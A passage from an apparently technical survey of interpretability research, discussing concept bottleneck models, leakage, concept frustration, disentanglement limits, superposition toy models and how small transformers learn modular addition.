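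Leaving stamina off the list distorts the classifier's weights as well as lowering its accuracy. The best classifier gives speed a weight of 1 + c, although its true weight in the task is 1. When the covariance c is +0.5, someone reading the weights would overestimate by 50% how much a runner gains from getting faster while stamina stays the same. When c is −2, they would conclude that getting faster hurts. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A bottleneck can therefore reach the highest accuracy its list allows and still give a misleading explanation, even though every concept value is correct.

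The "frustration" in the paper's title occurs when a hidden concept's relations to two known concepts conflict with the known concepts' relation to each other, so it requires at least two known concepts. Parisini and colleagues imagine a traveller who believes that getting closer to the North Pole always means getting farther from the South Pole. The hidden concept is depth, and the traveller gets closer to both poles by digging downwards.

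The formula shows that whether frustration lowers the ceiling depends on the task. Take two known concepts with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and a hidden concept whose independent part has variance 1. The hidden concept has covariance +0.5 with the first known concept, and its covariance with the second is −0.5 in the frustrated case and +0.5 in the unfrustrated case. If all three concepts raise the task score equally, the ceiling is 85% with frustration and 87% without. If the second known concept lowers the score instead, the ceiling is 85% with frustration and 77% without. The bottleneck models in the paper's simulations were less accurate on frustrated data, but this can't be true of every task.

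The closed formula depends on the Gaussian distribution and the weighted sum. Parisini and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that most bottleneck models combine their concepts linearly, but a concept such as "has wings" takes only two values, so it is not Gaussian. The general ceiling holds without these assumptions, but both results assume that the model receives only the true concept values.

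### Concept scores can carry more than concepts

In practice, a bottleneck passes on predicted scores with many decimal places, which can carry information unrelated to the concepts. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves this for an extreme case in which random scores replace the concepts. A pretrained model turns each input into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and each of the k scores is a random weighted sum of those numbers. When a linear function of the embedding is approximated from the scores alone, the bound on the expected squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d. With an embedding of 512 numbers, 256 random scores halve the bound, and 512 bring it to zero.

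A bottleneck of 512 meaningless scores can thus match any linear classifier on the embedding, so high accuracy in a wide bottleneck is not evidence that its concepts suffice for the task. This problem is called leakage, because a concept's predicted value carries information outside the concept's meaning. Leakage doesn't contradict the ceiling, which applies to a model that receives only the concept values, because a leaky model receives more.

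### Why unlabelled data do not single out one set of features

To avoid the limits of a fixed list, one could let a network find the underlying factors of the data on its own. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one of its coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

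For example, suppose every image shows a disc whose size and brightness vary independently, each with the same Gaussian distribution around its average. Then (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent and have the same Gaussian distribution around their averages. A program could draw these two quantities at random, convert them back into size and brightness, and produce images with the same frequencies as before. A person would describe the discs by size and brightness, but there is no way to tell from the images which pair was used to generate them. If a method recovers one pair, each factor it finds is a mixture of both factors in the other pair.

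Locatello and colleagues extend this to any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many ways to remix the factors so that each new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution stays the same. For example, one can transform uniform factors into Gaussian ones, rotate them and transform them back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many examples.

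Assumptions about how the world produces the data can still single out one set of factors. For example, a classical result shows how to recover independent non-Gaussian signals from linear mixtures of them. A sparse autoencoder relies on a different assumption, that each input contains only a few features. Mixing features that are usually zero produces features that are zero less often, which tends to increase the sparsity penalty. This gives a reason to prefer one set of features over another, but it doesn't show that people would draw the same distinctions.

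The assumptions built into the methods of the time were not enough to separate the factors reliably. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets, and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers could not tell which without labels.

A concept list supplies the missing information only for the concepts on it. If the discs also vary in position and the list contains only "size", labels can determine the size feature, but brightness and position can still be mixed in infinitely many ways that fit the images and labels equally well. When a method learns extra features to cover what the list leaves out, which mixture it learns depends on the method's assumptions as well as the data.

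The theorem is about recovering the factors behind a data set, not the features of a particular trained network. Someone studying a network can also look at its weights and change its activations to see what happens. Two features that fit the data equally well may play different roles in the network's computation.

### A causal definition of a match

A feature can match the labels perfectly and still represent the wrong thing. If every plane in the data has blue sky behind it and no bird does, a feature that tracks blue sky matches the category "plane" exactly, so H(C|F) and H(F|C) are both zero. More photographs of the same kind will never reveal the mistake, but testing the feature on a plane pasted onto a grey background will.

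Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, build this kind of test into their definition of alignment, by which they mean a match between a machine's representation and a person's concepts. They imagine giving the person a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the machine's features. If turning the "plane" knob moves one feature and no other knob affects it, the person can safely give that feature the name "plane". In the simplest case, where people can change each concept without affecting the others, the definition has two conditions:

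- Each feature depends on a single concept. While that concept stays fixed, the feature stays the same no matter how someone changes everything else.
- The relation is monotonic. As the concept's value increases, the feature's average value either always increases or always decreases.

Every listed concept also needs at least one feature. Several features may follow the same concept, as readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit both follow temperature.

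The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, and it is too weak on its own. A thermometer that shows 7 at 20 degrees, 3 at 21 and 12 at 22 meets this condition because its reading depends only on temperature, but nobody could guess what it would show at 23. The second condition rules out thermometers like this one.

This definition is stricter than requiring a low concept loss. The blue-sky feature fails it because changing the sky changes the feature even when the plane stays the same. The human simulator in the vault example fails too, since tampering with the camera can change its answer even when the diamond hasn't moved. A merged feature fails because more than one knob moves it. The two features in the bird split also fail if the list contains only "bird", because moving a duck from a pond to a field switches one feature off and the other on. But a readout that adds them together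 passes, so a misaligned layer can support an aligned readout. Like a concept loss, the definition applies only to the features that people are supposed to understand, so it doesn't constrain unmatched features.

Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned features cannot leak. In their example, a model learns the shape and size of figures in an image, and a second model tries to predict the figures' positions from those two features. If the features contain no information about position, the second model can do no better than guessing. They also claim the converse, that zero leakage implies the features contain no information about position. This appears to be mistaken, because the data-processing inequality they cite runs in the opposite direction. A leakage test can miss information that its task does not require. For example, if the features encode a figure's vertical position and the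 task is only to predict whether the figure is on the left or right, measured leakage is zero even though the features contain information about position.

Alignment also determines how many labels people need. Suppose a representation encodes ℓ yes-or-no concepts by an arbitrary one-to-one code. Learning the internal states for some combinations of concepts need not help with any other combination, so in the worst case someone must label all 2^ℓ of them. If the representation is aligned, changing each concept once is enough to find its feature. For the 10 clinical concepts in Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays, an aligned representation would need about 10 labelled cases, compared with 1,024 in the worst case. Real representations are rarely arbitrary codes, so the number of labels needed usually lies between these extremes.

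Human concepts often come in groups that are hard to separate. A network may store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while people think of left-right and up-down. Marconato and colleagues allow a network to mix concepts within a group as long as a person can anticipate how changes in one description affect the other. Only user studies, not mathematics, can show what people can anticipate, and this varies from person to person. "Intraepithelial" is a useful concept for a doctor but meaningless to most patients, so a representation aligned with a doctor's concepts may be opaque to a patient.

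Even perfect alignment between a model's features and human concepts doesn't guarantee that people can correct the model safely. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and a model may have one feature that correctly tracks the metal's temperature and another that correctly tracks its colour. But if the model has no internal link between the two features, someone who raises the temperature value will still see the colour value for cold metal.

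Like a concept list, the knobs cover only concepts the person already has, so the definition does not indicate what an unmatched feature represents.

### More distinctions than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use a different formal argument to try to show that there must be more to a network than people can name. They call the distinctions that a language model uses but no human concept adequately captures "xeno-representations". Part of their case is a counting argument.

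The argument starts with the set of all internal states that a layer of the network can be in. Any subset of these states defines a property, because each state is either in the subset or outside it. Human descriptions, including mathematical formulas and computer code, are finite strings of symbols, so there are only countably many. If the layer has infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem shows that there are uncountably many subsets of those states. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

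Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so they have finitely many states. With N states there are 2^N properties, and anyone can in principle describe each one by listing its states. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and replace the claim about impossible descriptions with one about impractically long ones. For example, a layer of ten on-or-off neurons has 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives only about 10^148 strings of up to 100 characters, so almost none of these properties can be described in 100 characters or fewer.

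The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to a panel of ten light switches, which has no alien concepts. Almost all of the properties are arbitrary lists of states that no part of the system responds to. Suppose a neuron in the next layer switches on when a weighted sum of the ten inputs passes a threshold. Such a neuron can compute fewer than 2^100 of the properties, and ten weights and a threshold fully describe each of those.

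A whole network also has a finite description, because its code and weights are finite and together specify every feature it computes. Pierucci and colleagues count code as a description, so no property that lacks a finite description can be a feature of a real network. The description may be far too long to understand, and the feature may not match any human concept. Whether a shorter description exists, or whether people could learn the feature from examples, depends on which features training has produced, and counting subsets doesn't show which those are.

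Pierucci and colleagues accept this limit. They say that the distinctions a trained model uses are an empirically selected part of the space of possible properties, and that whether any lie beyond human concepts is an empirical question. They therefore propose looking for stable features that affect a network's behaviour before trying to name them.

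## Experiments in which the true concepts are known

When a feature in a trained network disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong, as with the majority-vote wing colours in Koh and colleagues' bird data. Researchers can rule this out by generating the data from concepts they chose, or by picking a task they understand completely, such as arithmetic. Any mismatch must then come from the network or from how they interpret it.

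### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built artificial data in which every input is a list of numbers, and each number is by definition the value of one feature. A feature is zero most or some of the time, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h, then tries to reconstruct the original:

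h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with each feature weighted by its importance. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so we can see from W which features the network has stored and which directions overlap.

Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to store five features. If the features are always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four of them in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. If each feature is zero 90% of the time, it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

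The simplest example has two equally important features and one dimension. The network could store one feature and always guess the average for the other, or it could store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h stands for the first feature and a negative h for the second. This recovers both features exactly unless both are active, when they partly cancel. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 for storing only one feature and p²/3 for storing both. Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. When p is 10%, storing only one gives about nine times the loss of storing both.

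Two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions only because the ReLU removes the negative value that one, when active, would add to the other's reconstruction. A purely linear network gains nothing from storing more features than it has dimensions. The calculations also explain why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

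### Clean features and polysemantic neurons

The compressed list h in this network has no special axes, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change the network's output. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to h, so that a single entry behaves differently from a mixture of entries. They gave the network ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 copies for each setting, and examined the copy with the lowest loss.

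| Chance that a feature is active | Features stored | Neurons that store a single feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 5% to 8% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, every neuron takes part in four features. Someone who inspects a single neuron will see it respond to four unrelated things, but they can find all ten features by inspecting pairs. The neurons are polysemantic, but the network still represents the planted features separately rather than merging them.

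Widening a layer may not give each feature its own neuron. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when there are more neurons than features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that sparsity penalties and noise can produce polysemantic neurons.

Partly polysemantic neurons are easier to mislabel. When Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. A person or language model that reads only the strongest examples will name the neuron after its main feature, and that name will be wrong for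 much of the neuron's activity. This is a good reason for labelling pipelines to sample weaker activations too.

The same toy world can also produce a real merge. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions to represent six features, grouped in three pairs. The features in a pair were always active together but had unrelated values. Fur and ears might behave roughly like this in an image classifier. When the pairs were active 5% of the time or less, the network gave each feature its own direction. When they were active 25% to 50% of the time, it used only one direction for each pair, representing the sum of the two values. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce the same activations as 0.5 and 0.5, so no readout can tell them apart. The researchers defined the features as separate, but the network merged them because they occurred together and it had only two dimensions for all six.

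### Adding by rotation

When researchers train a network on arithmetic, they know the right answers but don't specify which features it should use. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums during training and learned to answer nearly all of the rest correctly.

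The network adds by rotation. It turns each number n into an angle, 2πkn/113, for a few fixed values of k called frequencies, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs using the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines, which gives the angle for a + b. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score is highest when c is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

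A single frequency does not clearly separate the correct answer from every wrong one. At k = 14, the correct answer scores 1, and an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total, and the answer that is too large by 8 scores about 1.4.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also identified ten directions in the network's neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without those directions, the network did worse than random guessing.

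None of the usual ways of labelling a feature would have revealed this. One short formula exactly describes the direction for the cosine at frequency 42. But the direction takes its highest values when the two inputs add up to 0, 35, 78, 70 or 43, and a person who saw only those examples would probably call it polysemantic.

For these features, conditional entropy can also indicate a perfect match without showing how the network adds. Because 113 is prime, each frequency puts the 113 numbers at 113 different positions on the circle. Each position therefore corresponds to exactly one number, so H(C|F) and H(F|C) are both zero if the concept list consists of the numbers themselves. But how the network adds depends on which numbers are neighbours on the circle, and at frequency 42 the neighbours of 0 are 35 and 78. A concept loss that rewarded the network for representing each number correctly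 would also fail to capture this arrangement.

### Finding the right description

Networks trained on the same sums don't always use the same procedure. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls adding angles the Clock algorithm and describes an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, in networks with a similar structure. These networks find the midpoint between the two points on the circle and use its position to work out the answer. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input, can switch the network from one algorithm to the other. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once.

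Whether these networks differ depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In one network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart. Each such group narrows the answer to evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together identify one. Two networks can therefore have different features at one level and the same features at another, so it is risky to conclude from a low similarity score that their ontologies differ.

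A feature may fail to match a human concept only because nobody has tried the right description yet. Researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, unlike networks trained to add, which use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which broke the features down into waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the same network uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups.

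Rotations also appear in larger and less artificial systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models, trained on general text, represent numbers as generalised helices and add them with the Clock algorithm. A helix moves steadily along one axis while turning around it, so it can represent both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. The decimal system that people use has similar cycles, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits repeat every hundred. In preliminary tests on one of the models, adding along the straight axis alone would have been much less accurate.

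These features were unexpected, but humans already had the concepts. Mathematicians knew about sines, remainders and discrete logarithms long before neural networks existed. In Been Kim's picture, the features are in M ∩ H, although few people would have put them on a list of concepts for addition.

### Missing concepts that contradict the listed ones

Researchers who plant the concepts can also deliberately leave one off the list to see what happens. Parisini and colleagues did this to study concept frustration, which they define for two listed concepts and one candidate for an unlisted concept, each represented by a direction in the activations. Two directions have a positive similarity if they tend to push the task's answer the same way, and a negative similarity if they tend to push it in opposite ways. The three concepts are frustrated if the product of their three pairwise similarities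 is negative. This happens, for instance, when the candidate has a positive similarity to both listed concepts but they have a negative similarity to each other.

The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. The frustration score for each pair of listed concepts is the strongest conflict that any candidate produces, on a scale from 0 (no conflict) to 1. To calculate the similarities, Parisini and colleagues train an unrestricted model on the task and give more weight to directions that strongly affect its predictions on borderline cases.

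They tested the score on the traveller and the two poles, where the hidden concept is depth. The three concepts conflict on a round Earth, but on a flat one depth has no effect on the distances to the poles. Over 50 simulations, the average score was 0.20 on the round Earth and 0.13 on the flat one (p < 0.01). A version of the score based on ordinary angles between directions did not distinguish the two worlds. But the flat-Earth score should be close to zero, so a single score of 0.13 would not be evidence of a missing concept.

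The main experiment used 600 synthetic datasets with 50 concepts each, of which 10 to 40 were on the list. The hidden concepts either were independent of the listed ones, reinforced the correlations between them, or conflicted with those correlations.

| Hidden concepts | Bottleneck accuracy | Unrestricted model's accuracy | Error in predicting listed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 94% | 2 |
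| Reinforcing | 72% | 94% | 41 |
| Frustrated | 70% | 94% | 64 |

The unrestricted model's accuracy differed by an estimated 0.2 percentage points between the reinforcing and frustrated conditions, which was not significant (p = 0.13). Frustration therefore made the task harder for the bottleneck without making it harder in general. But only about two of the eight points that the bottleneck lost came from the conflict of signs, because the rest of the loss also appeared when the hidden concepts reinforced the listed ones.

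The accuracy ceiling from the previous section doesn't explain those two points either. Frustrated datasets had more recoverable unknown signal than reinforcing ones, which by itself would raise the ceiling, and the other terms were equal or did not differ reliably. A more likely explanation is that the bottlenecks predicted the listed concepts less accurately under frustration (last column of the table), so they were working from worse concept values. This is a problem with learning the concepts, and it can occur even when the list of concepts looks adequate.

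The frustration score is harder to interpret on these datasets. Both the activations and the task score are weighted sums of the concepts plus noise, so an ideal unrestricted model would respond to a single direction in the activations. Each similarity would then be exactly 1 or −1, depending on whether the two concepts push the same way along that direction. Three such signs can never conflict, so the ideal score is zero in every condition. The trained models averaged 0.016 for independent concepts, 0.028 for reinforcing ones and 0.037 for frustrated ones. These differences are statistically clear, but they must come from the trained models falling short of the ideal. The round-Earth test avoids this problem because its task, deciding whether a treasure is within a given distance, is not a weighted sum.

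Parisini and colleagues then used real data, with human concepts that they could include or leave out. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment were opposed, but both were positively correlated with sentiment strength. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. White upperparts were associated with a gull-like shape and with a solid wing pattern, but the shape and the wing pattern tended not to occur together. For each task, the researchers compared a bottleneck with the first two concepts to one with all three.

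| Task | Frustration, two concepts | Frustration, three concepts | Accuracy, two concepts | Accuracy, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 73% | 81% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 64% | 76% |

Adding the missing concept reduced frustration between the first two in both tasks (p = 0.0488 each time), but this is weak evidence. Each p-value comes from ten rounds of training on one dataset, and any two rounds share almost 90% of their training examples, so they are far from independent. The gains in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.058 for sarcasm and 0.097 for the birds). Parisini and colleagues also chose triples they knew were frustrated, and did not report what happens when the third concept causes no conflict. Adding any useful third concept might have lowered the frustration score.

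Even if the score works, it can only show that the list is missing something and point to a direction in the activations. Someone still has to work out what that direction represents, which was easy in these experiments because the researchers had removed the concept themselves.

### What small, planted worlds cannot show

Experiments with planted concepts can produce splits, merges and gaps in a list and test whether a method detects them, but they can't include a concept that no human has, because researchers plant concepts they already know. Arithmetic gives a network more freedom to find a solution that people didn't expect, but the rules of addition are exact and mathematicians have studied them for centuries. There is no similar theory of sarcasm, so no short formula may exist for a network's sarcasm features.

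Toy worlds also cannot show how common each mismatch is in practice. Whether Elhage and colleagues' networks stored features separately, overlapped them or merged them depended on how often the features were active, how important they were and which ones occurred together. The researchers chose these values themselves, and nobody knows the corresponding values for a large language model. Groups at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, reproduced some of the basic results, but the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition are quite different when the network uses an activation function other than ReLU. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will.

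Scale is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain how one layer does one task, and they note that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder problems. They could also check their explanation against the known rules of addition. Networks trained on photographs or ordinary text have no list of true features to check against, so a method that recovers every planted feature in an experiment may still miss real features or produce false ones in these networks without anyone noticing.

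## What happens when the concept list is incomplete

Unlike Parisini and colleagues, someone who builds a bottleneck for real X-rays or photographs does not know which concepts the list lacks. The model's accuracy may not reveal that any are missing, because a model that receives predicted concept values can often use their decimals to exceed the accuracy that the listed concepts alone would allow.

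### How one concept's score carries another fact

The earlier example has 50 birds, 25 on water and 25 on land. The task is to pick out the birds on water, and the concept list has a single entry, "has wings". Every bird has wings, so the true concept value is the same for all of them, and a model that uses only that value can reach at most 50% accuracy.

Suppose the network scores "has wings" at 0.93 for birds on water and 0.87 for birds on land. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%. The final layer multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 90, which gives 3 for a bird on water and −3 for a bird on land. If a positive result means "on water", the network classifies every bird correctly. The explanation shows "has wings: yes" for every bird, so a user can't tell from it which birds are on water.

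This leakage raises the concept loss only slightly. Scoring the land birds at 0.87 instead of 0.93 adds about 0.05 bits to the average concept loss, while the task loss can fall from 1 bit to almost nothing. With the objective L_task + λ · L_concept, λ would have to be above 20 for the leakage to increase the total loss. Even with such a λ, the network could use scores of 0.93 and 0.92 with a larger weight in the final layer, which would add less than 0.01 bits to the concept loss.

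*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value gives more information about the answer than its true value does. In the wings example, the true value gives 0 bits and the predicted value gives 1. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the predicted value gives more information about another concept than the true value does, as when the score for "has wings" reveals the colour of the beak.

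### Joint, sequential and independent training

Whether a bottleneck leaks depends partly on how its concept predictor and final layer are trained. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures. Joint training fits the two together, so they can learn to pass extra information about the answer through the exact concept scores, such as 0.93 versus 0.87. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then fits the final layer to its predictions. The concept predictor isn't trained to encode the answer, but the final layer can still use any extra information in the decimals. Independent training fits the final layer to the true concept labels, so that layer doesn't learn to use the decimals this way.

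In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of these procedures. They graded arthritis in knee X-rays using only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time, a bottleneck so narrow that it should have failed. They compared each bottleneck with a model that received the concept's true value.

| Final layer's input | Error with one concept (mean of ten) | Error with all ten |
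|---|---|---|
| Predicted values, joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Predicted values, sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Predicted values, independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the error stayed between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever single concept was on the list, although using the concepts' true values gave errors from 0.59 to 0.80. Since the network graded knees about equally well with any one concept, it was evidently not relying on that concept's meaning.

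Sequential training can leak information, even though the sequential models did only slightly better than the true values. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score "is a four" and "is a five", for which the right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true concept values are useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for fours, and different digits lie at different distances, so the scores contained information about a task the first network was never trained on.

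Mahinpei and colleagues also tested joint training with a concept missing from the list. Each case consisted of three independent numbers, and the model had to predict whether at least two were positive. The concept list recorded the signs of only two of the numbers. When those signs differ, the answer depends entirely on the third number, so a model given only those two signs can be at most 75% accurate. The researchers measured performance by how often a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. On this measure, the true signs of the two listed numbers gave 87.5%, and the jointly trained bottleneck gave 99.9%. Either of the bottleneck's two concept scores alone could partly predict the sign of the unlisted number.

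Rounding the decimals is the obvious way to stop them from carrying information. A bottleneck with soft concepts passes on probabilities, while one with hard concepts passes on only zeros and ones. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared the two on the bird photographs used by Koh and colleagues. They counted a photograph's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

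| Bottleneck | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48% | 73% |
| Soft, sequential | 46% | 74% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 48% | 75% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 48% | 83% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82% |
| Hard | 68% | 80% |
| Hard, each concept predicted in light of the earlier ones | 81% | 82% |

In the fifth row, the network almost never described a bird correctly but still identified its species four times out of five. But the effect depends on the data. When Havasi and colleagues predicted a warning score from hospital records, joint training was only about two percentage points more accurate than independent training.

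The table does not isolate the effect of soft versus hard concepts, because the hard models also trained for more than twice as long and had a more flexible final layer. These differences probably explain why the plain hard model predicted concepts so much better than the soft independent one, since both learned the concepts from the same labels without regard to the species. The last row is more informative. There, the hard model nearly matched the best leaky one after Havasi and colleagues changed its concept predictor to represent relationships between concepts, such as that a bird with one wing colour is unlikely to have another. The 112 concepts fully determine the species, so no concept was missing, and the soft joint models were partly compensating for a predictor that treated each concept separately.

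Rounding also works only if each value represents the concept it is labeled with. The 112 yes-or-no values have far more combinations than there are species, so a jointly trained hard bottleneck could encode the species in a pattern of wrong concept values. Havasi and colleagues avoided this by training the two halves of their hard models independently.

### Measures of leakage

Concept accuracy can miss leakage completely, so researchers have developed separate scores for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains two linear classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concept values and one from the predicted values. The leakage score is the average amount by which the second classifier beats the first as concepts are added one by one. In the paper's example, a model that has to recognise men encodes the name of a basketball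 team in the value for "young".

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked, and the measure followed the expected trends. But the estimate's stability depended on the classifier they used, and the number of concepts and input features strongly affected the result.

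A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both forms of leakage for four designs in a synthetic benchmark, using one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for inter-concept leakage. An energy-based design scored 0.002 and zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing can leak through the concept values.

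High leakage scores are also ambiguous. In the knee experiment, the independently trained models had slightly lower errors than the true values for six of the ten concepts, although their final layers had never been fitted to predicted values. This is possibly because radiologists grade each concept in whole steps. A prediction of 1.6 for bone spurs may describe a knee better than 1 or 2, and the extra precision is still about bone spurs. A leakage measure that treats the labels as the concept's full meaning counts that precision as leakage.

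### What happens when a person corrects a concept

Bottlenecks are supposed to let people improve an answer by correcting a concept, but leakage can cause a true correction to make the answer worse. Suppose a user looks at a bird on land, sees that it has wings, and replaces the score of 0.87 with 1. This erases the decimals that the final layer was using, so the layer computes 100 × 1 − 90 = 10 and outputs "on water". If the user does this for all 50 birds, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction is true.

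Havasi and colleagues found the same problem. When they replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the soft models trained jointly or sequentially quickly became less accurate, and these models still misidentified some species even when given every true concept. The hard models and the soft independent model improved with each correction. The independent model's final layer was trained on zeros and ones, the same kind of input that a correction provides.

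Leakage doesn't always have this effect. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the bird concepts and found that several leaky designs responded to corrections at least as well as an independently trained bottleneck. In these designs, a correction changes the concept's value without erasing the other information. They also were either trained with corrections or had little room for unlabelled information. The harm therefore comes more from storing extra information in the number that the user overwrites than from the information itself.

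### Giving the extra information its own place

If the concept list omits information the task needs, a designer can add a free channel, a part of the model that carries information with no human label. The simplest version adds unlabelled units next to the concept values. With 22 bird concepts and 500 free units, Espinosa Zarlenga's model identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without free units. Both models predicted the listed concepts about equally well.

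The free units don't automatically learn the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their three-number model one free unit, hoping that it would represent the unlisted sign. It did so inconsistently across training runs, and it sometimes also contained information about the listed signs. One would expect this from Locatello and colleagues' theorem, since the labels don't determine which mixture the free unit should learn.

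Concept embedding models spread the free channel over the concepts themselves. As Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe them, the network computes two vectors from the input for each concept, one for when the concept is present (v₊) and one for when it is absent (v₋). It mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability p:

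v = p · v₊ + (1 − p) · v₋

The final layer receives v instead of p. For a bird on water, v₊ can include an entry for water, and that entry remains when the user sets p to 1. Training randomly replaces some of the predicted probabilities with the true values, so the final layer learns to respond to corrections.

In a concept embedding model, each concept's name describes a vector that may contain almost anything. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that concept embeddings tend to amplify leakage and can make a model less interpretable than an ordinary bottleneck. In the synthetic benchmark of *Measuring What Matters*, a concept embedding model scored 0.098 for task leakage and 0.024 for inter-concept leakage. Both scores were nearly twice those of the ordinary bottleneck.

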